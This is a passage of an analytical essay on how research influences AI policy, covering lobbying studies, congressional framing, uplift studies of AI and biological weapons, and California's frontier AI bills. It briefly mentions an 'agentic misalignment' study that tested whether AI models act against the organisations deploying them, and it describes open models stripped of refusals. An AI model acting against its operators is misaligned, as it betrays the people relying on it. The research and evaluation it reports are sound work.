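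News reports offer a check that doesn't depend on interviewees' memories. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) used articles published around large international AI events. It identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. But journalists can only report the influence they discover, and they have more reason to write about a company that gets the policy it wants than about one that doesn't.

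Researchers who do sociotechnical work, which studies the social and economic conditions around an AI system as well as the technology, are often told to "translate" their findings for policymakers. In *Troubling translation*, Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025) examined this kind of research in the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up, and the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative. They conclude that simplified communication is not enough, and that researchers also need to build relationships with officials and practitioners.

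This fits the argument by Cash and colleagues that people who can't assess a study judge it by its source. However, two case studies cannot show how much a relationship adds to research of the same quality. Companies can build relationships too. NIST (2024) listed Amazon, Anthropic and Apple among the consortium's first members, alongside Apollo Research, which tests AI models, and a technology institute belonging to the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation. If relationships matter most, a company with permanent staff in Washington has an advantage over a sociologist with one relevant paper.

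### What state legislators say and how they vote

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports on a survey emailed to 7,355 US state legislators in December 2021, which received 129 responses from 44 states. Legislators ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI. Republicans ranked private companies one standard deviation higher than Democrats did. Democrats ranked academics higher than Republicans did on AI policy in general, but on average both parties ranked academics second on ethical and social issues and third on security and economic competitiveness.

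These rankings probably overstate the influence of research. The survey option was "academic researchers and think tanks", so a Democrat and a Republican could both choose it while thinking of organisations that rarely cite the same papers. Respondents could also say they listen to experts whether or not they do. When Schiff and Schiff emailed the same population, offices responded to stories about as often as to expert information. The 2% who answered the survey were presumably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Only about 43 of them were Democrats, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference between the parties.

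The survey also found more agreement on general principles than on rules. Almost everyone (96%) supported managing AI carefully, and 65% wanted to start regulating immediately rather than wait. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation to softer forms of oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans.

Jacobson and colleagues also studied legislation that passed in three states between 2019 and 2022. One example is a 2019 Idaho bill on software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The bill's supporters first warned of racial bias in the software. Opponents replied that the bias was theoretical, while the unfairness of cash bail was real. The sponsor then emphasised transparency instead, and legislators removed a requirement to show that the software was free of bias. The amended bill, which opened the software to public inspection, passed unanimously.

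The director of the American Bail Coalition, a trade association for companies that insure bail, helped to draft and amend the bill. Those companies lose business when courts release defendants without bail, which the software was meant to make easier. The warnings about bias may well have been correct, but they also served an industry that wanted to slow the software's adoption. This is strategic use, and would have been however good the studies of algorithmic bias were. A local example also seems to have helped. When a representative of the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions, some legislators who had opposed the bill became interested.

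Ten insurance associations testified against a 2021 Colorado bill on insurers' use of AI, and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. In 2022, six academics supported a Colorado bill to restrict facial recognition in schools and policing, and it won some Republican votes. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that academics can help make a bill bipartisan.

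Colorado's two bills differed in too many other ways to establish this. The insurance bill regulated private companies with long experience of lobbying, while the facial recognition bill mostly concerned public bodies. Only two industry witnesses opposed the facial recognition bill, and the state's association of police chiefs favoured a pause on buying the technology. The bill also combined policing with education, which Jacobson and colleagues treat as an example of "subsystem shopping", or attaching an issue to whichever established policy area gives it the best chance. All six academics took the same side, so the case cannot show whether legislators would have noticed a difference in the quality of the academics' evidence.

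A 2019 Illinois bill required employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews, and to get their consent. It left its House committee without witnesses or debate and became the first state law on AI in hiring. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment that would make certain employers report applicants' race and ethnicity. The amendment met resistance because it required more than the original bill, which had passed easily because it required little of anyone. Neither result seems to have depended on research.

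Jacobson and colleagues studied only measures that passed, because these leave fuller records. They therefore could not compare the successful bills with any that failed despite strong academic testimony. If such failures are common, the Colorado case gives too favourable an impression of what academics can do.

### Frames and claims in Congress

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) studied which frames members of Congress take up from public debate. He compared their posts about AI on Twitter with 4.9 million posts by the public from 2017 to 2019, using keywords to identify three frames: innovation, ethics, and competition with other countries. Congress posted about 22% more about AI in weeks when public posting about it was one standard deviation higher. The increase was 20% for posts about innovation. The estimates for ethics (13%) and competition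 (4%) were not statistically significant.

These figures don't quite establish the contrast that Schiff draws between innovation and ethics. The increase across Congress was 0.46 posts a week for innovation and 0.26 for ethics. Judging from the published p-values, the gap is smaller than one standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. The public's ethical concerns may have had nearly as much effect as its economic ones, or no effect. Schiff also warns that outside events could have prompted both the public and Congress to post.

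The long-term trend is more informative about research. Over the three years, the share of Congress's AI posts that mentioned ethics rose from almost nothing to about half, while the public's share rose only from about 5–6% to 8%. Most of Congress's interest in ethics must therefore have come from somewhere other than these public posts. Academic work on bias and accountability is one possible source, but *New York Times* coverage of AI also moved towards ethics in the same period, and Schiff did not measure what members or their staff were reading.

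Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She found three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators repeated: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies promote American values.

Leach also argues that senators dropped qualifications from the testimony they heard. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not. At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, included both among AI's "enormously productive uses". The British ministers dropped a caveat in their letter in much the same way, but the parallel is inexact because Blumenthal could have got the idea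 elsewhere, and he also mentioned X-ray screening, which needs no future breakthrough.

Some of the unsupported claims came from outside companies. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has called for a pause in AI development, told senators that machines with general intelligence would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. According to Leach, Russell did not explain the evidence for this figure at the hearing.

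The hearings also suggest that a warning can change how a legislator sees a problem without changing what he is willing to do. Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who both testified at the second hearing, had signed a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. Blumenthal said at the hearing that superhuman AI might be a couple of years away, but he did not expect a pause and compared the industry to a gold rush. Leach attributes this to the belief that AI is inevitable, though Blumenthal may also have been judging what Congress would pass.

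Leach set out to find industry-dominated ways of talking about AI, and she quotes representative examples without counting how often each idea appeared. Her study therefore shows that senators and executives said similar things, but not how common this was or who persuaded whom. Her figures for industry's dominance are also inconsistent. She writes that 21 people testified, but later describes industry representatives as ten of sixteen participants, which is a clear majority of sixteen but just under half of 21. The ten may include Bengio and Gary Marcus, whom she assigns to the technology industry although both are academics who have criticised how companies develop AI.

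### Advisers paid by outside organisations

Research can also reach a legislator because someone who favours it pays the legislator's adviser. One academic told Wei and colleagues that some government posts have no public funding or rely on a third party for funding, which companies can provide. Wei and colleagues also cite a 2023 Politico report by Bordelon, whose headline described important congressional staff in the AI debate as "funded by tech giants like Google and Microsoft".

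Companies may have respectable reasons for doing this. One interviewee said badly designed regulation is bad for business, so a company might pay for technical staff to make sure the rules work. The former congressional staffer said more technical expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. This could happen because an adviser favours her funder or because she knows enough to see that a proposal would fail, and an interviewee who sees only the result cannot tell which.

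Although Wei and colleagues studied only corporate influence, the same argument applies to philanthropy. A foundation that worries about catastrophic risk could pay for fellows who share its concerns, and those fellows could give legislators safety studies the legislators would otherwise never see. If a legislator cited one of these studies, she would have read it because of the fellow's access to her, though the fellow might have chosen it over another for its quality.

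Companies also gain access to government by hiring former officials. Another interviewee recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had joined Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Microsoft might have had two seats anyway, because it is one of the largest companies in the field. The experts disagreed about how much these job moves mattered for AI policy in early 2024.

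Measuring the effect of funded advisers would require knowing what an office was doing before the adviser arrived. Offices that ask for an AI fellow are probably interested in AI already, so a simple comparison with other offices would exaggerate the fellow's influence. If a programme had more willing offices than fellows, it could assign the fellows at random and compare the bills later sponsored by offices with and without a fellow.

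### Practitioners on what holds policy back

People who try to influence AI policy for a living disagree about whether research is the main constraint. Their accounts rest on personal experience, and they tend to recommend the kind of work they already do.

Some think the problem is the form in which officials receive research. The organiser of a recent competition for AI policy advice complains that most work on AI safety policy reviews technical risks and avoids the difficult parts of implementation. An official may have 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. Entrants therefore turned forecasts into short papers with options and a recommended decision. The organiser reports great success from taking finished advice, or even draft legislation, directly to government. The Brazilian mayors' experience fits this, since they went home with template letters. But judges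 graded the competition's 29 entries, so the competition did not test whether officials would act on them.

The organiser also believes that a think tank's influence often depends more on its proximity to power than on its reports, and gives the example of a British think tank that has published similar reports for years but has far more influence when its political allies are in government. If this is accurate, it helps separate the effect of use from that of quality, because the reports stayed much the same while their audience changed. However, this is one person's impression, without any measure of the reports' quality or use.

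The head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, argues in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that governments and companies already know of many useful safety measures but don't apply them, mainly because few influential policymakers have ever had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. In the author's view, more researchers will not help much if nobody talks to those policymakers. The author admits to a conflict of interest, since CeSIA does the kind of advocacy that the essay asks funders to support.

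Some of the essay's evidence does not fully support its conclusion. Its author searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found the word "takeover" in only one. A reader then pointed out that about 7% raised concerns about losing control of AI without using that word. The author accepted this but maintained that fewer than 1% explicitly discussed the risk as existential. The essay also reports that 84 of 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023 (87%) were with industry, while Wei and colleagues give industry's share as 77%. By either figure, companies seem to have had much more access than anyone else, but neither measures what the meetings achieved.

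According to the essay, a single meeting with a minister's adviser will achieve almost nothing, because even long doorstep conversations change voters' attitudes only slightly. Hjort and colleagues did change policy with a single session for Brazilian mayors, but only on tax letters. A minister who becomes worried about catastrophic risk still has to persuade a government.

The CeSIA head includes a paper on "agentic misalignment" in every presentation to policymakers. Researchers tested whether AI models would act against the organisations using them, and the CeSIA head considers the paper a substantial improvement on earlier demonstrations of risk. When Claude Mythos Preview appeared, officials became more interested in cyber security but often asked whether the model was just hype, and the CeSIA head had to assure them that the underlying trend was real. These experiences suggest that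 officials need both a convincing result and someone they trust to vouch for it.

In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, calls it reasonable to assume that some important groups would care more about AI safety if they had more or better information. She adds that the assumption "has limits", and her example of the AI summits shows one. Britain called its 2023 meeting the AI Safety Summit, but its successor in Paris in early 2025 was called the AI Action Summit, and the American vice president said there that he had not come to talk about safety. A loss of evidence can hardly explain the change, since the earlier research was still available. Whittlestone therefore also recommends making proposals that actually serve governments' other goals, and preparing policies for when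 interest returns.

A disagreement described in the CeSIA essay offers a stronger case for better evidence. The AI policy writer Dean Ball takes the possibility of superintelligence fairly seriously, but he wants more confidence before governments intervene because he fears they will lock in bad rules. The essay's author thinks the disagreement is mainly about how likely a catastrophe is. If so, research could matter a great deal to people like Ball. In terms of the earlier calculation, he starts with a lower probability and has a higher threshold for action, so only a strong study would move him. The essay recommends repeating the same message through many independent voices, but that would give him little reason to change his mind if those voices all relied on studies he had already read.

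## Studies of AI and biological weapons in the debate over open models

Developers cannot recall an open-weight model once they have released it, and users can remove its safeguards. In the 2023 debate over these models, some researchers therefore feared that they would help people with no scientific training make biological weapons. Several of the most prominent warnings relied partly on the same study. Testing the claim requires an uplift study, which compares people who use a model with people who have only the usual sources, such as the internet. The studies that advocates of restriction cited at first had no internet-only group.

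### Two studies from 2023

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise from an MIT course in which students who were not scientists spent an hour finding out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested possible viruses and advised on several steps towards obtaining one. Soice and colleagues concluded that once pandemic agents were credibly identified, language models would make them widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training. But no students tried the same task with a search engine, so the exercise could not show that chatbots made it easier, and it did not test whether anyone could carry out the advice.

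Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) studied open models specifically in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* They held a hackathon in which participants pretended to be planning an attack and put openly malicious questions to two versions of Llama 2, a model that Meta had released for download. One was the ordinary version, and the other, nicknamed "Spicy", no longer refused such requests. Participants found some but not all of the information on the researchers' checklist. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of future, more capable models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, however well developers had safeguarded the models.

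The hackathon compared a version of the model that refuses with one that doesn't. This can show what removing the safeguards does, but not what the model adds to a search engine, which is what this conclusion depends on. Even the effect of the safeguards is hard to isolate, because participants could search the web as they went and use an answer from either version to write their next question.

### The policy paper and its sources

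*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 policy paper by Seger and colleagues, argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. Biological weapons were one of several dangers it covered, along with fraud, surveillance and cyber attacks. Seger and colleagues cited the MIT exercise to support the claim that language models may reduce the expertise needed for dangerous biological research. The hackathon study came out too late for them to use.

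In early November 2023 a writer called 1a3orn published *Propaganda or Science*, an essay that traced every citation about biological risk the writer could find in the policy paper. The essay proposed that evidence against open models should show both that the models provide information people can't easily get elsewhere and that lacking this information is a serious obstacle to making a biological weapon. If the hard part is the laboratory work or getting the materials, a chatbot that provides the information will not make much difference.

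None of the sources met both conditions. Some were background papers about AI tools for chemists, and those tools required considerable expertise to set up. 1a3orn found only a passage in OpenAI's documentation to support a claim that GPT-4 could re-engineer known harmful compounds. The passage was about compounds "publicly available online", which suggests that the model added little to an internet search.

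Another source was Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), which argued that language models may lower the barriers to misuse by making existing knowledge more accessible. Sandbrink ran no experiments, described the risks as largely speculative, and left open how much better chatbots are than search engines at teaching dangerous subjects. Seger and colleagues did not contradict the paper, since they cited it for what future models could do, but a reader who saw only the footnote would not have known how tentative the paper was.

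Sandbrink had also cited the MIT exercise, and so had a statement by the group Helena Biosecurity, listed elsewhere in the policy paper's references. Anyone who took these for separate findings would have counted one study several times, like the official in the earlier calculation.

1a3orn thought the best evidence in the paper came from Anthropic, which had worked with biosecurity experts who spent more than 150 hours testing its models. Anthropic reported that a model without safeguards could speed up misuse of biology compared with the internet alone. The effect was probably small, it said, but might become serious within two or three years. Comparing the model with the internet was the right approach, but Anthropic did not publish the data or explain how the experts had made the comparison, so outsiders had to decide whether to trust the company.

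The essay concluded that the footnotes gave an illusion of evidence. 1a3orn pointed out that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, had funded many of the people and organisations involved, and offered two explanations. Either the funder wanted to know the answer and the researchers neglected to include control groups, or it wanted something to put in the footnotes of papers that argued for restrictions. The second explanation would mean that the strategic use of the research was planned before anyone did it.

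### Replies to the critique

One of the hackathon study's authors replied and conceded the main criticism, that including a group limited to Google would have made the study substantially more rigorous. The team had discussed including one but decided against it. The author also agreed that the study does not support the claim that current open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts, but stood by the conclusion about future models.

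The author also said that the team could perhaps have made the same argument without an experiment, but ran one because they thought it would make the argument clearer to policy audiences. The hackathon seems to have served partly to illustrate a view the researchers held for other reasons. That is close to strategic use, though the view may still be right.

The author argued that a chatbot is useful because it works like a cheap tutor. A beginner in a laboratory learns faster by asking a senior student many questions, even when the answers are in print somewhere. 1a3orn replied that most such questions sound innocent, so a closed model would answer them too. If so, restricting open models would remove little of the danger, even if the tutoring matters a great deal.

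Other readers objected that 1a3orn had misread the policy paper by describing it as a call to ban open models. Seger and colleagues had written in a footnote that they did not claim existing models were already too risky, and they asked developers to assess the risks before each release. 1a3orn accepted that the essay should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models, but noted that the paper's predictions had no fixed date while its recommendations applied immediately. One of the policy paper's authors thought the criticism of the biological literature was valid.

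Even with a control group, an experiment in 2023 could measure only the models of that year. Predicting what later models could do also requires an argument about how fast they will improve. The control group would provide a starting point for that prediction. If the chatbots of 2023 had already been much better than a search engine, the concern about their successors would have been stronger.

The suspicion about funding has less support. An employee of another organisation funded by Open Philanthropy said that the funder had almost never asked them to work on anything specific. 1a3orn also approvingly cited a paper arguing that knowledge is not the main obstacle to making these weapons, and its author worked at an institute that Open Philanthropy had funded.

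A biosecurity researcher said that people in this field often rely on evidence they think is too dangerous to publish. The researcher admitted that this leaves mistakes uncorrected, because outsiders can't check whether a secret example shows what its holders think it shows. 1a3orn thought that anyone who wants laws based on secret information should be especially careful with the evidence they do publish, and should pay critics to test it.

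### The first bills and the 2023 executive order

American politicians started to act before most of this argument took place. In July 2023, a month after the MIT exercise appeared, Senators Edward Markey and Ted Budd introduced two bills on AI and biological threats. In *Sens. Markey, Budd Announce Legislation to Assess Health Security Risks of AI*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2023) mentioned "increasing warnings" about the danger but named no study. It did name four organisations that endorsed one of the bills, including the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

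That bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act, would have required a health official to study whether AI could help people develop biological or chemical weapons, and to summarise the findings in the national health security strategy. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as defunct. Seger and colleagues cited the bill as a sign that lawmakers were beginning to take the threat seriously. A reader could therefore take the bill and the research as support for each other without finding a controlled comparison in either.

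President Biden issued an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It defined "dual-use foundation models" as large general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security or public health. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) noted in a public comment that the first dangerous capability on the order's list was making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

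The MIT exercise was designed to investigate the same concern, but executive orders do not cite their sources, and officials could have got the idea elsewhere. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told Congress that summer that models might soon fill in the steps that would-be attackers could not find in textbooks. The hackathon study came out in the same month as the order, almost certainly too late to affect it.

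Apart from reporting duties tied to training compute, the order's provisions on this subject were mostly meant to gather information. It directed officials to assess how AI might help people make biological weapons and to set up a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. On open models, it directed the Commerce Department to consult the public and write a report. Uncontrolled studies are a reasonable basis for seeking more information, so their weaknesses probably did little harm at this stage.

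### Controlled studies and the NTIA report

Better evidence came in January 2024. Christopher Mouton and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, had small teams plan a biological attack on paper, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. Experts rated how workable the plans were, and the ratings showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups. OpenAI then tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, giving a random half of each group access to GPT-4 in addition to the internet. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

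In July 2024, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, after receiving 332 comments and holding two public events. NTIA concluded that the evidence was not sufficient to show either that restrictions on open models were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set for each risk, and restrict access to models only if the risks became serious enough.

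NTIA based its analysis on marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other existing technology. It also said that information may not be the greatest obstacle to making these weapons, since someone still has to produce them physically. These are roughly the two conditions 1a3orn had proposed, though there is no sign that NTIA took them from the essay. It repeatedly cited a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues on the societal impact of open models, which also dealt with marginal risk. If officials learned from such work to compare open models with existing technology, that was conceptual use, and it may have mattered more than any one experiment's result.

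NTIA cited RAND's study in five notes to the report's *Public Safety* section, on points including how unclear the added risk from open models was and how much physical work a weapon requires. It cited Seger and colleagues three times, but only on how users can remove safeguards, and Sandbrink once, for the opinion of "some experts". It did not cite the MIT exercise or the hackathon there. NTIA also used comments in its discussion of specialised biological models, quoting the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's example of an open model that someone had retrained on virus data less than a month after its release.

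NTIA could have chosen RAND's study for its design or for its conclusions. The study differed from the uncontrolled ones in both, so an agency that already leaned towards openness would have made the same choice. The notes also leave out OpenAI's study, which had a control group and found small gains that could have been due to chance. An agency that selected studies only by their design would probably have cited it too.

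In the weapons section, NTIA wrote that no current model offered any uplift on these tasks compared with information on the internet. This is the section's most confident claim, but NTIA cited no uplift study for it. The only source in the note is an announcement about AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins, and NTIA presented it as a counterpoint. RAND's study is not enough to establish the claim, because failing to find a significant difference between small groups is much weaker evidence than showing that there is none. A few paragraphs earlier, NTIA had written that the added risk "remains unclear".

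NTIA's (2024) fact sheet was more one-sided than its report. NTIA introduced the fact sheet by saying that it was issuing recommendations "in support of" making powerful models widely available, but the report found that the evidence did not settle the matter. NTIA described its approach as following longstanding American policy in favour of wide access to digital technology. A government that began from the opposite presumption could have used the same finding to justify restrictions until developers showed that their models were safe. The choice of default therefore affected the recommendation at least as much as any study did.

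### After the report

If policymakers were following the evidence, they should have cited the uncontrolled studies less often after January 2024. In February 2025 Budd and Markey reintroduced one of their 2023 bills, which would require a public health strategy for AI-related threats. The press release *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2025) supported the bill with a study about the design of toxic chemicals, a newspaper report about a Chinese chatbot, and the MIT exercise. According to the release, the MIT students had found that chatbots can help people without laboratory training to "develop viruses", though the students had only collected advice. The release mentioned neither RAND's study nor OpenAI's, both of which were a year old by then.

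Parts of the senators' statements were almost the same in 2025 as in 2023, including Budd's line about not being caught flat-footed. The background section, however, now listed studies. This looks like symbolic use, with research added to support a bill that the senators had already written. But the MIT exercise came out shortly before the first version of the bill and may have been one of the "warnings" that prompted it.

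More balanced information was easy to find, so a lack of it does not explain the omission very well. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, a briefing for members of Congress, says that some people have played down what current AI can do in the life sciences, and that someone would have to make and test any biological design to know whether it works. But press releases are written to advocate, and few offices would use one to list studies that weaken their case.

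By then, President Trump had revoked the executive order. He did so on his first day in office in January 2025, fulfilling a campaign promise, and uplift studies played no part in the decision. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models and also called for stricter screening of DNA orders. Two administrations that disagreed about much of AI policy therefore reached similar positions on open models, one after a long review of the evidence and the other mainly for reasons of competition and innovation. This makes it harder to attribute the result to the review.

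AI developers, by contrast, became more cautious. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, reserved for models that might substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic had not established that the model increased this risk, but could no longer rule it out. In July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, also as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it would help a novice cause severe harm. The timing fits Anthropic's 2023 forecast of two to three years, but this is weak confirmation because Anthropic made both the forecast and the later judgement about its own model.

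### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested what people could do in a laboratory, whereas the studies of 2023 and 2024 had tested what they could find out or write down. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned about half to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the rest to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled part of the process of producing a virus. The researchers switched off the models' safety classifiers, registered their main outcome in advance, and had staff judge the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

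Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three central tasks, the study's main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

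Participants who had access to AI rated it less helpful at the end than near the start, while those without access became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. The models often gave wrong technical recommendations, and participants who used them more did no better at growing cells.

The main result is weaker evidence than it seems because there were so few successes. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If AI doubled the odds, the trial would find no significant difference 64% of the time, compared with about 95% of the time if AI had no effect. That finding is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely if AI has no effect as if it doubles the odds.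 An official who had thought the two equally likely should now put the probability of no effect at about 60%. The trial is more informative about larger effects. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, so an official who had thought a tripling and no effect equally likely should now put the probability of no effect at about 78%.

In the same month, another study of novices, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), reported a much more alarming result. It used computer-based tests, with no laboratory work. Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and novices with AI often scored close to or above human experts. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. The exception was a test of long written answers about virology, on which novices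 with and without AI did about equally well.

| Study | Comparison | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | None | Advice that students got from chatbots | Advice on several steps |
| Gopal and colleagues, 2023 | The same model with and without refusals | Information found in a hackathon | Some of the checklist, but not all |
| RAND, 2024 | Internet only | Written plans | No significant difference |
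| OpenAI, 2024 | Internet only | Written answers | Small gains, not significant |
| *LLM Novice Uplift*, 2026 | Internet only | Computer-based tests | About 5% without AI, over 17% with it |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Internet only | Three central laboratory tasks | 6.6% without AI, 5.2% with it |

The two 2026 results are compatible, because answering questions about biology is different from doing laboratory work. But they would be easy to use selectively. Supporters of restrictions can cite the large gain in accuracy and opponents can cite the laboratory trial, and both would be citing a study with a proper control group. The laboratory trial is more relevant to the risk of an attack because it is much closer to what a terrorist would have to do, although participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and some tasks were simpler than the real ones.

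Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The models they tested date from mid-2025, newer ones are more capable, and a more practised user might get more help from them. The tested models included Opus 4, which Anthropic had released with its stricter safeguards. The trial doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to take precautions, since the data are still compatible with an effect large enough to worry about.

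The advisory board that authorised publication included representatives of two of the trial's funders: the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies set up, and Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. The companies may prefer reassuring results and a biosecurity funder may prefer worrying ones, so the direction of any influence is hard to judge. Choosing the main outcome measure in advance limited how much either funder could have influenced the findings.

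### Whether precaution could justify acting on weak studies

Seger and colleagues argued for caution because a release cannot be undone, dangerous abilities have sometimes appeared unexpectedly, and it was prudent to assume the next generation of models might have such abilities. Their argument did not depend on the MIT exercise, and the chatbot's answers in that classroom add little to it.

Its strength depends on how bad the harm would be, what waiting would cost, and whether waiting would reveal anything. Suppose that releasing a model has probability $p$ of leading to a disaster with cost $L$. Waiting for a study costs $c$ in lost benefits, and the study would detect the danger, if it exists, with probability $d$. Ignoring false alarms, waiting is worthwhile if

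$$p \times d \times L > c.$$

If $p$ is 2% and the disaster would be 100 times as harmful as the delay (both numbers are invented), waiting is worthwhile only if the study has more than a 50% chance of detecting the danger. Hong and colleagues calculated a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which is too low to justify waiting, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which is high enough. If the disaster would be 1,000 times as harmful as the delay, either chance would be high enough. None of the studies in the table measured how harmful a disaster would be, which can affect this calculation more than anything they did measure.

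Precaution can justify acting on weak evidence, but officials should choose measures they can defend if the danger turns out to be small. The Markey and Budd bills called for an assessment and a strategy, which would do little harm if the fear were mistaken. Screening DNA orders makes sense whether would-be attackers learn from a chatbot or a textbook. A ban on releasing capable open models would do much more harm in that case. NTIA pointed out that a ban would also hinder the research needed to find out whether it was justified.

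One reader of 1a3orn's essay suggested temporary rules while researchers ran better studies. 1a3orn replied that regulators are averse to risk and seldom loosen existing rules. A law could deal with this by expiring on a fixed date unless legislators renewed it. Gopal and colleagues had proposed making developers liable for catastrophes and requiring them to buy insurance. Insurers would then have reason to want good studies, though 1a3orn expected the cost to amount to a ban.

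NTIA worried that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after someone had developed or released a dangerous model. It proposed testing the best closed models, whose abilities are a good indication of what open models will later be able to do, and measuring how far behind the open models are. Hong and colleagues' trial was a test of this kind, since it used closed models with their classifiers switched off. It ended in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. If open models catch up in less time than it takes to plan, run and publish such a trial, the evidence will still arrive too late to affect the decision to release them.

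## The standard of evidence and California's frontier AI bills

Officials have to decide how much evidence of a danger to require before they act, because that evidence may arrive too late. The International AI Safety Report calls this the "evidence dilemma". Measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, especially if AI capabilities jump suddenly. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) quoted this warning in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which advised the state on regulating the most capable models.

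In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on advanced AI by State Senator Scott Wiener, and said that regulation must be based on empirical evidence. Experts whom Newsom had recruited then wrote the California report, and a year after the veto he signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener on the same subject. Because the sponsor, the governor and the subject stayed the same, the two bills are an unusually good case for asking whether the research made the difference.

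### Policy that produces evidence

In July 2025, 20 scholars published a paper in *Science* on how evidence should inform AI policy. The lead author, Rishi Bommasani, said in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that most people accept that evidence should inform policy, but fields differ on what counts as evidence. Health officials may expect a randomised trial, while economic officials act on forecasts.

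The scholars mainly propose that governments use policy to generate evidence, so that a lack of it doesn't stop them from acting. They want AI companies to disclose more about how they reduce risks. Companies would also have incentives to let outside organisations test models before release, and to publish the results along with how much time and access the testers had. Independent researchers who test models in good faith would get legal protection, known as a "safe harbour". Governments would also support reviews that bring the evidence together, such as the International AI Safety Report, and help scientists work towards a consensus.

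The safe harbour is meant to protect researchers who test AI models for safety flaws. According to Bommasani and colleagues, companies' terms of service often prohibit such testing, so someone who exposes a flaw risks losing access to the model or being sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for this protection.

Supporters of a disclosure rule only have to show that outsiders lack information they need, which is much easier than proving that AI is dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on transparency. The average score was 31% for information about reducing risks and 15% for information about a model's effects after release. Bommasani helped create the index. It measures what companies disclose rather than how safe their models are, but disclosure is the right thing to measure for this argument.

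### The case against a high bar

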